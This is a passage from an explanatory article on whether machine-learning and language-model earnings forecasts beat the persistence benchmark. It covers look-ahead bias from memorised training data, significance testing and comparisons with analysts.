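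Other researchers have given up on predicting the amount and predict only the direction. For example, in a draft of *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data*, Chen, Cho and colleagues (2022) used more than 12,000 variables to forecast whether annual earnings would rise in the test years 2015 to 2018. HKUST (2025), one team member's university, quotes their view that forecasts based on company characteristics are "not substantially more accurate" than the random walk. In a side analysis of earnings levels with 24 variables, they did compare machine learning with persistence, and Hess and colleagues report that the machine-learning model did worse.

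Chen and colleagues' main result is an area under the curve of about 68%. If one company's earnings rose and another's fell, their model gave the first a higher chance of rising about 68% of the time. A random ranking would score 50%, and so would persistence, because it forecasts no change for any company. The model also beat analysts and two simpler statistical models, which are harder to beat than persistence on this measure.

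The University of York's *AI outperforms humans in predicting company profits, study finds* (2026) reports a similar result. Researchers used the accounts of more than 21,000 US companies from 1967 to 2022 to predict whether earnings would be higher or lower than in the previous year, and were right 70% of the time. Neural networks did best. The announcement reports no comparison with persistence or with always predicting a rise, and does not give the share of years in which earnings rose, so readers cannot tell how much the networks improved on these simple forecasts.

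The York researchers found that recent quarterly trends were especially useful for predictions one year ahead. Last-quarter persistence, which assumes that each of the next four quarters will match the latest one, could use much of the same information. Suppose a company without a seasonal pattern earned 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 in the four quarters of last year, a total of 1.90. The forecast for this year would be 2.20, a rise of 16%. This rule would have been a better test of the networks than a coin toss.

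The largest margin comes from *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It reports that machine-learning forecasts of earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's from 2005 to 2023. The forecasts come from *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing* (Bianchi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which restricted the model to information available when each forecast was made. The model could depart from the analysts' forecast only when doing so had recently improved accuracy, so it is partly a method for correcting analysts.

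The summary mentions no persistence baseline. Its chart shows only aggregate corporate earnings growth, so it does not test forecasts for individual companies. Analysts predicted growth of roughly 10–20% in most years, even as earnings collapsed in 2008. A forecast of no growth would have missed by less in that collapse and might have beaten the analysts over the whole period. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the 63% comes from the machine learning and how much from the analysts' optimism.

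## Have language models beaten it?

In a 2026 test on 50 large US companies, four recent language models forecast quarterly EPS with errors 27% to 49% smaller than those of same-quarter persistence. An older, smaller model tested in Poland did better than same-quarter persistence on two error measures and worse on a third. No other direct comparison had turned up by December 2026. Most researchers instead compare language models with analysts, or test only whether the models correctly predict a rise or fall in earnings.

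A language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. Unlike most of the models in the previous section, it can use a company's announcements as well as its figures. But its training text may include the results that a researcher later asks it to forecast.

### A small Gemini model in Poland

Kuryłek tested Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on the 267 Polish companies from his earlier studies. It is a small, cheap model that Google has long since replaced. Each request covered one company and one quarter, so a year's forecasts took 1,068 requests.

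The prompt contained the company's past EPS, its regulatory announcements from five quarters and five worked examples. It told Gemini to forecast revenue and costs, estimate a tax factor from recent quarters, assume that the number of shares would not change, and then calculate:

EPS = (revenue − costs) × tax factor / shares

The tax factor is net profit divided by gross profit, and "gross profit" in Polish accounts usually means profit before tax. The prompt specified EPS exactly one year ahead, although the paper also describes forecasts one to four quarters ahead. If every forecast was for a year ahead, Gemini's latest information was about as old as the figure used for the persistence forecast, so neither method had a timing advantage.

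| Measure | Same-quarter persistence | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| MAAPE, 2017 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| MAAPE, 2018 | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| MAAPE, 2019 | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| RMSE, 2019 | 0.937 | 0.861 |
| MAE, 2019 | 0.705 | 0.655 |

The 2019 differences were statistically significant on all three measures, but those for 2017 and 2018 were not. Gemini's RMSE was 8% lower than persistence's, and its MAE was 7% lower. Gemini was probably more accurate than persistence for companies with high EPS and less accurate for those with very low EPS. Most of the gap behind Gemini's higher MAAPE came from the first and fourth quarters. In the second and third, the two forecasts had almost the same MAAPE.

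Gemini also gave each forecast a certainty rating from 0 to 1. Most ratings were near 0.6 or between 0.7 and 0.8, and few were below 0.4. Yet its MAAPE for 2019 was equivalent to missing by 89% on every forecast.

Kuryłek chose the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, by comparing results for 2019, the main test year. A temperature of 0.2 gave the MAAPE of 0.725, while 0 gave 0.743 and 0.4 gave 0.731. Picking the best of the three on the test year gave Gemini a small advantage, but persistence had a lower MAAPE than Gemini at all three temperatures.

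A more serious problem is that Gemini 2.0's training data may include the earnings it was forecasting, because Google trained it years after 2019. Kuryłek replaced the companies' names and tickers to keep the model from using those results, but an announcement about a particular contract or acquisition can identify a company without naming it. If Gemini did use results from its training data, its errors are too low on every measure. Its failure to beat the random walk on MAAPE is therefore more reliable than its wins on RMSE and MAE.

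### Look-ahead bias from training data

In an ordinary historical test, a researcher can prevent look-ahead bias by checking the date of every figure. With a language model, checking the dates in the prompt is not enough. If a researcher asks a model trained in 2025 to forecast the retailer's earnings for early 2019 using only documents from 2018, the model's training text may still include the 2019 results, news stories about them and later articles explaining why the year went well.

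Telling the model to ignore later information does not solve the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models often reproduced past economic and financial figures almost exactly, even when the prompt set a historical date. Hiding company names helps only partly, because models can recognize a disguised company from context, according to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a test of lookahead bias in financial models. It also lists earnings figures among the things that models recall.

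Gao and colleagues developed a way to measure the problem. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Since the prompt contained no news, the probability it gave to "up" and "down" together measures how much it recalls:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

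Kodak's shares rose by roughly 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a $765 million government loan, and the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for that day. If a researcher showed the model the loan announcement and asked for a forecast, the answer would probably be right, but it would be little evidence of the model's ability to forecast.

The next step is to check whether the model's forecasts work better where its recall is stronger:

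outcome = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

If d is positive, the forecasts are more informative for the companies and dates that the model recalls, which suggests that they rely partly on memory. Gao and colleagues found a positive d when they used news headlines to forecast share returns and earnings calls to forecast capital spending. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32% for returns and 12% for capital spending.

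Recall fell almost to zero after the model's training data ended in December 2023, and d was no longer statistically significant. This change is hard to explain without memory, although d could also be positive if well-known companies were easier to forecast. The study did not test EPS forecasts, where the bias could be much larger or smaller.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* reports evidence of the bias when models predict companies' risk factors from earnings calls. *Caution Ahead*, a paper on AI models in accounting and finance, argues that this bias may explain much of the apparent success of commercial models.

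The most reliable solution is to test a model on earnings announced after its training data ends. Ideally, the forecast date should also fall after that point. If a model's training data ends in June 2026 and the retailer announces its April-to-June results in August, the model can't have seen the results. But if the forecast is supposed to date from 31 March, the model may still use news from April to June that no forecaster had at the time.

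This makes clean tests slow and small. A new model can be tested on only a few quarters of unseen earnings before its developer replaces it, and those quarters may all come from the same economic conditions.

### Newer models on US earnings

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' financial knowledge extends in time, then tested four of them on quarterly earnings: Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

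The forecast date was the day before the quarter began. The prompt included revenue, net income and GAAP EPS for the latest four reported quarters, EPS for the same quarter a year earlier, and the company's commentary and guidance. The models had no web access or other tools. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers averaged the errors.

They split the results into an earlier period, which each model's training data probably covered, and a later one, about which the model had little financial knowledge. The earlier results came out between April and November 2025 and the later ones between April and October 2026, though the exact months vary by model. The table gives average errors in basis points of the share price.

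| Model | Earlier: model | Earlier: same-quarter persistence | Reduction | Later: model | Later: same-quarter persistence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.1 | 25.7 | 37% | 31.0 | 42.2 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.8 | 27.3 | 49% | 30.3 | 44.8 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.2 | 27.5 | 48% | 31.8 | 44.8 | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2 | 27.5 | 41% | 31.9 | 44.8 | 29% |

On a $20 share, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were off by an average of six cents in the later period, compared with nine cents for persistence. All four models beat same-quarter persistence in both periods, though the paper reports no significance test for these differences.

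#### Did memory produce the lead?

Li, Wan and colleagues also asked the models to state each company's EPS, given only its name and the quarter. They counted an answer as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the actual figure, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct for 87% of the earlier results but only 31% of the later ones. OpenAI released the model on 9 July 2026 and its later test period began that month, so nearly all of the correct answers from that period must have been guesses rather than figures learned in training.

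Sol's lead over persistence shrank from 49% to 33% in the later period. It should have disappeared if Sol's forecasts had relied entirely on remembered results. Some of the decline may have come from losing the help of remembered results, but the later quarters were also harder to forecast, and persistence's error rose by 64%.

Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, was given the same questions so that the two effects could be separated. Its error was 4.9 basis points larger than Sol's in the earlier period and 5.7 in the later one, so by this measure Sol's advantage did not shrink when it could no longer recall the results. In percentage terms, however, Sol's lead fell from 26% to 16%. With only 50 companies, the test is too small to show which comparison is the better guide.

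The older model also provides the cleanest evidence against persistence. Alibaba published it in 2024, before any of these quarters began, so look-ahead bias can't explain its lead. Its errors were 28% to 33% smaller than those of same-quarter persistence in the earlier periods and 14% to 20% smaller in the later ones.

The later period is a slightly less strict test for the four newer models. Sol's financial knowledge extended to about June 2026, and many of its later forecasts were for quarters that began in April. Those forecasts could therefore have reflected some news from the quarters themselves, though not the results.

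#### How strong was the baseline?

Earnings at these companies were mostly growing, so same-quarter persistence without drift was usually too low. A rule that always predicted a rise from the year before was right for 77% to 81% of the earlier results and 72% to 73% of the later ones. Adding drift, or using Foster's 1977 model, might have reduced the language models' lead.

The researchers also scored last-quarter persistence and the average of the latest four quarters. They report that both became less accurate in the later period, but give no figures. The early forecast date put last-quarter persistence at a disadvantage. On 31 March, most companies had not yet reported their January-to-March results, so a forecast for April to June would have to carry forward October-to-December earnings.

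Company guidance may account for another part of the lead, since the persistence forecast cannot use it. That would fit a conclusion in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that current evidence does not show language models extrapolate numbers better than specialized forecasting models. Rerunning the test without the guidance and commentary would show how much the text contributed.

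The models' lead was much smaller when the researchers scored only the direction of the change from a year earlier:

| Model | Earlier: model | Earlier: "always rise" | Later: model | Later: "always rise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85% | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 79% | 74% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 79% | 76% | 72% |

The older Qwen model did worse than "always rise" in the later period, with 64% to 69%, even though its EPS forecasts were more accurate than persistence. It seems to have been good at predicting roughly how much a company would earn, but not whether earnings would be higher or lower than the year before.

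The sample favors persistence in one respect, because the researchers left out forecasts where the company had disclosed a large one-off item in the target quarter or the same quarter a year earlier. Same-quarter persistence would have carried the year-old items forward, whereas a language model given the disclosures could have excluded them.

The test may also understate what language models can do. Li, Wan and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, which limits how much they work through a problem before answering. Asking the models for the most accurate answer possible made little difference, cutting Sol's later error from 30.3 to 29.3 basis points and slightly raising Luna's. The researchers also left a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the earnings test, though they measured its financial knowledge.

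### Language models against analysts

The first large studies compared language models with analysts, and GPT-4 was less accurate. Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, gave it 6,848 earnings press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen US companies and asked it to forecast GAAP EPS for the next quarter. Its average error was 4.8% of the share price, compared with 3.2% for analysts. The median errors were 0.8% for GPT-4 and 0.4% for analysts.

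The releases covered two years around April 2023, when the model's training data ended. GPT-4's forecasts were worse than the analysts' by 1.7% of the share price before that date and by 1.5% after it. Memory evidently did not help the model much, since its forecasts were worse even for quarters its training data could have covered. But the gap widened to 2.1% in the fourth quarter after the cutoff, perhaps because the model's general knowledge was going out of date.

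GPT-4 may well have been less accurate than persistence, though Li, Tu and Zhou did not test this. In the 1977–1979 data described earlier, same-quarter persistence had a typical error about 32% larger than that of analysts one month before the announcement. In Li, Tu and Zhou's study, GPT-4's average error was 50% larger than the analysts', and its median error was twice as large. The comparison is rough because the companies and forecast horizons differ.

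The prompt may explain part of GPT-4's poor result. It included income statements for the latest three quarters but not for the quarter before them, which is in the same season as the quarter being forecast. Same-quarter persistence uses only the figure from that missing quarter. To forecast the invented retailer's holiday quarter, GPT-4 would have had income statements only for the three quarters without a holiday peak, though the press release might have mentioned seasonality.

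*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 smaller open models on US quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024. The models received the managers' discussion of results from each report, the analyst consensus, and the ranking of the company's figures against those of others that filed on the same day. They then forecast GAAP EPS for the next quarter.

The strongest models were more accurate than the median individual analyst in roughly 40–43% of cases, and more accurate than the best analyst in 22–25%. An analyst of average accuracy would beat the median about half the time. The models fell short of that even though they could read a report published after the analysts had made their forecasts, and their training data probably covered much of the test period.

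Wang and colleagues also tried a second format, in which the models adjusted the consensus instead of making their own forecasts. This raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error by 10.8 in the study's EPS units. That increase is larger than the limit of 3 that the prompt set on each adjustment, so a few extreme cases probably dominate the average. The win rates are a better guide, and they show little change against the median analyst but a fall of 7.4 percentage points against the best analyst.

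This study has no persistence baseline for EPS either. Its prompts gave the company's rank on EPS, not the figure itself, so the models again had no direct way to start from the same quarter a year earlier. With the information they were given, the models in both studies did worse than analysts. These results are weaker evidence about how a current model would do if given the full earnings record.

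*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested language-model agents on a related task, deciding whether to buy shares before 598 earnings announcements. The agents' decisions mostly matched a rule of buying before every announcement, and none of them beat the study's simple comparison strategies. Profitable trading is a harder test than accurate forecasting, because the share price already reflects what investors expect.

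### GPT-4 and the direction of earnings

In the best-known positive result from 2024, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 standardized annual accounts without company names and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. They found that GPT-4 predicted the direction more accurately than analysts and as accurately as a machine-learning model built for the task.

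GPT-4 correctly predicted whether earnings would rise or fall about 60% of the time and analysts about 53%, according to *AI vs Humans*, a blog post by Portrait Analytics, which builds AI tools for investors. The post puts the score for always predicting a rise at 55%. GPT-4 therefore beat that rule by about five percentage points, half its lead over a coin toss, and the analysts did worse than the rule. GPT-4 reached 60% only when told to calculate financial ratios and reason from them. It did much worse when simply asked for a prediction.

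The accuracy also declined over time. Li, Tu and Zhou note that Kim and colleagues reported only 50.25% for 2020. When Li, Tu and Zhou ran their own test on quarterly earnings, GPT-4 was right 49.3% of the time and analysts 71.1%. Newer models scored 74% to 88% in *FinCutBench*, but much of the difference from the earlier scores comes from the companies and period tested, since always predicting a rise scored at least 72% there.

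The paper's status is also uncertain. Nikolaev withdrew a newer version in February 2025, and a policy brief on the same work, *Large language models and the future of financial analysis*, carries a notice that it has been temporarily withdrawn for revision at the author's request. Neither notice says that the results were wrong, but the five-point lead over the "always rise" forecast is small enough that a revision could change it substantially.

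## What does beating the persistence forecast show?

Beating the persistence forecast shows that a forecaster was more accurate than one simple rule, for one group of companies over one period, by one measure of error. People often infer much more from it, but each further claim has to be tested separately.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The forecast uses more than the last reported figure | Comparison with a stronger baseline |
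| It would win in other years and for other companies | Diebold-Mariano test, with errors grouped by date |
| It adds to the analyst consensus | Encompassing regression |
| It contains information that share prices do not | Share returns after the forecast |
| Someone could make money from it | The same returns after trading costs |

### A neural-network win from 2020

In *Earnings Prediction with Deep Learning*, Elend, Tideman and colleagues (2020) trained two kinds of neural network to forecast the quarterly EPS of US companies. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps from earlier quarters. The other was a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides small filters along the series and spaces their inputs further apart in each layer to cover a long history. Both used accounting data from the last 20 quarters and share returns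 from 20 trading days. The baseline was a persistence forecast that repeated the previous quarter's EPS.

In the final test, the LSTM's MSE was 30.0% lower than persistence's and 12.2% lower than analysts'. The TCN's MSE was 30.8% and 13.2% lower, respectively. Both models' RMSE was therefore about 16–17% lower than persistence's and 6–7% lower than analysts'.

These figures also imply that analysts beat last-quarter persistence, with an MSE about 20% lower. The LSTM's MSE was 0.700 times that of persistence and 0.878 times that of analysts, so the analysts' MSE was 0.700/0.878, or 0.797, times that of persistence. The TCN's scores give the same ratio because both networks were compared with the same two forecasts.

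Elend and colleagues had chosen their network designs using an earlier test on the first half of 2017. The final test covered the second half. For non-financial companies, the results were:

| Cut in MSE | First half of 2017 | Second half of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM against persistence | 54% | 30% |
| LSTM against analysts | 15% | 12% |
| Analysts against persistence (calculated) | 46% | 20% |

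The network's lead over persistence fell by almost half, while its lead over analysts hardly changed. Most of the fall therefore came from a change in how well persistence did, as it was much easier to beat in the first half of the year. One likely reason is that the first half includes the first quarter, when last-quarter persistence did badly in the US data described earlier. Someone who saw only the two scores against persistence might think the network had become much worse.

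The final results cover only non-financial companies, although the abstract describes "a broad sample of US firms". In the earlier test, the TCN's MSE was 45% higher than the analysts' for financial companies and 6.5% higher for all companies together. The LSTM beat the analysts by 10% for financial companies.

The LSTM's skill score is 0.300 ± 0.012. Elend and colleagues trained each network several times (five in one part of the paper, three in another), and the margin is the standard deviation of the results. Every run used the same companies and quarters, so the margin measures how much the score depends on chance in the training, not how much it would change with new companies or a new year.

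The network's lead over analysts is less certain than its lead over persistence. Elend and colleagues list among their data fields a GAAP figure from Compustat (diluted EPS including extraordinary items) and a mean analyst forecast. If the analysts were forecasting street earnings, the mismatch made their measured errors too large. The network's true lead over them would then be smaller than 12%, and the analysts' lead over persistence larger than 20%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of language models by using a separate GAAP measure in I/B/E/S for both the forecasts and the actual figures.

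Elend and colleagues also capped EPS at the 1st and 99th percentiles because some extreme values were data errors. If they capped actual EPS but not the analysts' forecasts, a correct forecast of an enormous loss would have counted as a large error.

### Testing against a stronger baseline

A model could beat last-quarter persistence just by capturing the seasonal pattern. Suppose the company from the earlier example whose nonseasonal earnings had a standard deviation of $0.10 also has a typical seasonal change of $0.125 from one quarter to the next. Last-quarter persistence would have an MSE of 0.006 + 0.0156, or 0.0216, and same-quarter persistence would have an MSE of 0.0152. Same-quarter persistence would then have a skill score of 0.30 against last-quarter persistence, the same as the LSTM's. Elend and colleagues did not test same-quarter persistence, so their result does not show how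 much the networks learned beyond the seasonal pattern.

A researcher can rule out simple explanations for a forecaster's success by making the baseline stronger. If the forecaster also beats same-quarter persistence, it has done more than adjust for the season. Adding drift to the baseline rules out average growth as an explanation. Foster's 1977 model also accounts for the tendency of one quarter's year-over-year change to carry over into the next. A forecaster that still wins must be using something other than these regular patterns in past EPS.

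To find out which information gives a model its lead over the persistence forecast, the researcher can retrain the model without one of its inputs. For example, if the networks' lead disappeared without the 20 days of share returns, the useful information would have come from investors rather than the accounts. All the forecasts should also be made on the same date, so that none can use later information than the others.

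### Other years and other companies

The Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, is the usual way to test whether a difference in accuracy between two forecasts is more than luck. For each forecast, the researcher subtracts the model's error from the persistence error, using the study's chosen error measure. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. A large value means an average difference of that size would be unlikely if the two forecasts were equally accurate.

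Earnings tests need an extra step because companies' results are not independent. A recession lowers profits at hundreds of companies in the same quarter, and a model that leans toward lower forecasts will beat persistence for most of them at once. The researcher should therefore average the gaps across companies within each quarter and treat each quarter as one observation:

test statistic = average of the quarterly gaps / (their standard deviation / √T)

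Here T is the number of quarters. Suppose a model is compared with persistence on 1,000 companies for eight quarters, and the average gaps for each quarter, in basis points of the share price, are 6, 4, 5, −2, 7, 3, −4 and 5. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 3.9, so the standard error is 1.4 and the test statistic is 2.2. With eight observations, the statistic would have to exceed about 2.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

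The companies' errors move together, so the 8,000 gaps should not be treated as independent. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 60 basis points and the companies were independent, the quarterly averages would have a standard deviation of only about 1.9 basis points, but the actual figure is 3.9. Treating all the gaps as independent would reduce the standard error to 0.67 and raise the test statistic to 4.5, making the result look more conclusive than it is.

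The final test by Elend and colleagues covered half a year. If that amounts to two quarterly observations, the test statistic would have to exceed 12.7 to be statistically significant, so the test would probably miss even a large, real advantage over the persistence forecast. The test of language models on 50 US companies has the same weakness, because its later period also covered only a few quarters.

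Large samples can hide this problem. Harris and Wang, in *Model-Based Earnings Forecasts vs. Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, forecast annual EPS with a regression that uses earnings, the book value of shareholders' equity, share prices and accruals. One year ahead, the regression's average error was 6.0% of the share price, compared with 6.8% for annual persistence. The test statistic for that difference was 37, which is high enough to suggest that they treated the 87,309 forecasts as independent, although all of them come from about 40 years of data. The 12% reduction in error may well be real, but a test that used one observation per year would be more convincing.

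The standard error must also account for correlation between forecast errors when forecasts overlap. If each quarter a researcher forecasts earnings for the next four quarters, neighboring forecasts have three quarters in common, so a single surprise affects several errors.

Grouping by date accounts for luck in which quarters were chosen. To show that a model works for other companies, the researcher should also test it on companies not in its training data. No statistical test can cover conditions missing from the sample, so beating the persistence forecast in 2017 is little evidence that a model would beat it in a recession.

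A significance test is also no help if the researcher has scored the forecasts badly. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, studied forecasts of the daily level of the S&P 500 share index, which is close to a random walk. They identify three common faults:

- leaving out the persistence baseline
- smoothing the actual values before scoring the forecasts against them
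- running a model many times and reporting only the best run

They say these faults together can make a forecast that is no better than persistence appear to reduce the error by 30–40%. Elend and colleagues included persistence and reported averages across their training runs, so they avoided two of the three faults. Capping extreme EPS values is a milder form of the third, changing the actual figures.

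### Adding to the analyst consensus

A forecast that is less accurate than the consensus can still improve accuracy when the two are combined. Suppose the consensus has an RMSE of 8 cents and a model has an RMSE of 10 cents, with no bias in either and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The best weighted average gives the model a weight of 29% and has an RMSE of about 7.6 cents, which is 5% better than the consensus alone. If the correlation were 0.8, the best weight for the model would be zero. In general, the less accurate forecast gets a positive weight whenever the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller RMSE to the larger, which is 0.8 in this example.

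An encompassing regression estimates these weights from data:

actual EPS = a + b × (model's forecast) + c × (consensus) + error

If b is zero, the model adds nothing to the consensus, and statisticians say that the consensus "encompasses" the model. If c is zero, the consensus adds nothing to the model. If both are clearly above zero, each forecast contains information that the other lacks.

Harris and Wang ran this regression with their own model and the I/B/E/S consensus:

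| Horizon | Model's weight | Consensus's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Two years | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Five years | 0.86 | 0.13 |

All six weights were statistically significant. At one year the constant was −0.22, so if the model forecasts $2.00 and analysts forecast $2.40, the combined forecast is:

−0.22 + 0.80 × 2.00 + 0.31 × 2.40 = $2.12

A ten-cent increase in the model's forecast raises the combined forecast by eight cents, and the same increase in the consensus raises it by three. The analysts' weight falls by about half between one and two years, which is consistent with their declining accuracy at longer horizons. The model had a smaller average error than analysts at all three horizons, but their forecasts still added information.

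The analyst consensus probably deserves more weight than Harris and Wang's regression gives it. They compared it with net income before extraordinary items, which is close to GAAP earnings. In their data, the average one-year analyst forecast was $1.15 and the average actual figure was $0.60, although the two averages cover slightly different samples. The regression's constant corrects for an average gap like this, but not for one-off charges that differ from company to company, which make the consensus look less informative. The model may also have had a small timing advantage, because it used share prices from three months after the fiscal year-end, while the consensus came from the first month after the company announced its results.

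Harris and Wang left persistence out of these regressions because it explained less of the variation in future EPS than their other models. On its own, last year's EPS explained 36% of the variation in the next year's, compared with 33% for the consensus. Yet persistence had a larger average error, at 6.8% of the share price compared with 6.3% for the consensus. The two comparisons use different scales, but they show that a more accurate forecast can be less informative. A constant bias increases a forecast's error without reducing the information in it.

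To claim a practical improvement, a researcher should estimate the weights on earlier years and test the combination on later ones. Harris and Wang's regressions measure how well the combined forecasts fit the same years used to estimate the weights. With this many observations and only three coefficients, the regressions probably overstate the fit only slightly, but the weights could change over time.

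### What investors already expect

A forecaster who beats both persistence and the consensus may still know nothing that investors don't. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer them from how prices react to earnings. The best-known attempt concerns same-quarter persistence.

*Post-earnings announcement drift* explains that in an efficient market, prices would react quickly to earnings news and then stop moving predictably, so the continuing drift is an anomaly. One explanation is that investors compare earnings with the same quarter a year earlier and overlook what the change implies for the next quarter. The invented retailer's holiday earnings rose by ten cents. An investor who relied on same-quarter persistence would still expect 0.44 in the first quarter, while Foster's model, with f = 0.4, would predict 0.48. If most investors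 expected 0.44, the price would tend to jump when the company reported 0.49, and anyone could have predicted part of that jump three months earlier.

Bernard and Thomas (1990), in *Evidence that stock prices do not fully reflect the implications*, tested this idea on more than 80,000 earnings announcements. They simulated buying the tenth of companies with the largest positive earnings surprises and selling short the tenth with the most negative ones. (Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.) The surprises were measured against same-quarter persistence with drift. Ball and Bartov report the average returns over the three days around each of the next four announcements, after adjusting for the returns of companies of similar size:

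| Announcement after the surprise | Return |
|---|---|
| First | +1.32% |
| Second | +0.70% |
| Third | +0.04% |
| Fourth | −0.66% |

The returns fade and then reverse, as the yearly changes in earnings do. Ordinary compensation for risk can explain little of this over three days, and the estimated returns were positive in all thirteen years of the study. Bernard and Thomas suggested that prices partly reflect naive expectations.

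#### How naive were investors?

Ball and Bartov used the same data to measure how naive investors were. They related the three-day return to the current surprise and the four before it. If investors ignored the past surprises, only the current one should affect the return. If investors used them fully, the price should react only to the unpredictable part of the current surprise, so a good result after an earlier good result should bring a smaller gain.

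Moving from the lowest group of current surprises to the highest raised the return by 4.92 percentage points. The same move in the previous quarter's surprise predicted 0.443 of that move in the current quarter's surprise. If investors had been fully informed, the return would therefore have been 2.18 points lower (0.443 × 4.92). It was actually 0.98 points lower, or 45% of the full reduction.

| Quarters back | Link in the earnings data | Link implied by share prices | Share allowed for |
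|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.44 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Two | 0.13 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.06 | 119% |
| Four | −0.22 | −0.05 | 22% |

Investors behaved as if they knew the direction of all four links but underestimated their strength by about half overall. Ball and Bartov had doubted that anyone would use same-quarter persistence alone. That forecast treats a company as four separate businesses, one for each quarter, so a collapse in second-quarter profit would not affect expectations for the third quarter.

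This is a higher standard than beating persistence. If the correction for the retailer is four cents, investors who allow for half of it expect 0.46. A model that also forecasts 0.46 is more accurate than same-quarter persistence but gives investors no new information. To support the stronger claim, the model's forecast has to predict returns after it is published, because only the part of the correction that investors have not yet allowed for can move the price later.

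The reason for the underestimate remains unclear. Ball and Bartov found that prices generally allowed for more of the pattern at small companies than at large ones, even though small companies should have less sophisticated investors. Newspaper coverage was another possible explanation, because earnings reports usually compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. In the fourth quarter, the Wall Street Journal also printed full-year comparisons, which include the earlier quarters, but Ball and Bartov found no difference in how investors used past surprises then. Their sample includes only companies with 15 consecutive quarters of earnings. They note that this leaves out companies that failed or were taken over, and may exaggerate how predictable returns are.

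Jacob, Lys and Sabino give a different reason for caution in *Autocorrelation structure of forecast errors from time-series models*. Subtracting the year-ago quarter from an already stable series can create the pattern in yearly changes. They repeated the share-return tests and found the pattern in returns only at companies where the subtraction had probably created the pattern in yearly changes. They also found a similar pattern in the errors of Foster's model, so it is hard to tell from the tests whether investors were using same-quarter persistence or a more sophisticated forecast.

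Their result makes it harder to judge how naive investors were, but it does not fully explain the returns. A researcher's choice of formula can't move share prices, even though it can create a pattern in measured surprises. If prices already reflected everything in past earnings, last quarter's surprise, however calculated, should not predict this quarter's return. Jacob and colleagues themselves say their results do not rule out the earlier explanation.

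#### Which forecast is closer to investors' expectations?

Bradshaw and colleagues used share returns to compare persistence forecasts of annual EPS with analysts' forecasts. For each month before an earnings announcement, they measured the return from that month until the announcement. They related this return to the persistence error in one regression and to the analysts' error in another. If a forecast is close to what investors expected, its error should be close to the surprise that moved the price, and so should be strongly related to the return.

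The table gives the coefficient for persistence divided by the coefficient for analysts. A ratio below one means that returns were more strongly related to the analysts' errors.

| Months before the announcement | Last full-year EPS | Sum of the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 23 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 35 | 1.10 | 1.07 |

The link with analysts' errors was about twice as strong in the final month, based on the ratio of 0.47, although the draft's introduction says it was three times as strong. Updating the baseline with each quarter's results removed nearly all of the analysts' advantage in that month, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. From one to eleven months ahead, analysts were closer to investors' expectations whichever baseline was used. At about three years ahead, persistence was slightly closer.

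Ratios near one are hard to interpret. At 11 months, the two baselines are identical, yet slightly different samples give ratios of 0.72 and 0.59. If a change of sample can move the ratio by 0.13, a ratio of 1.03 is weak evidence that investors prefer persistence. A regression coefficient also depends on how spread out the errors are, so it would have been useful to compare how much of the variation in returns each error explains.

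Investors seem to discount analysts' optimism. When analysts forecast a rise in EPS, the ratio was 1.08 at seven months and 1.17 at 11 months, so last year's EPS was closer to investors' expectations than the analysts' higher forecast was.

This kind of test measures how closely a forecast matches investors' expectations, not how accurate it is. A perfect forecast would do very badly because its error would always be zero, and so would have no relationship with returns, even when the results shocked investors. Bradshaw and colleagues can therefore show that investors' long-range expectations resemble the persistence forecast, but not that the forecast contains information investors have missed.

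#### Has the drift disappeared?

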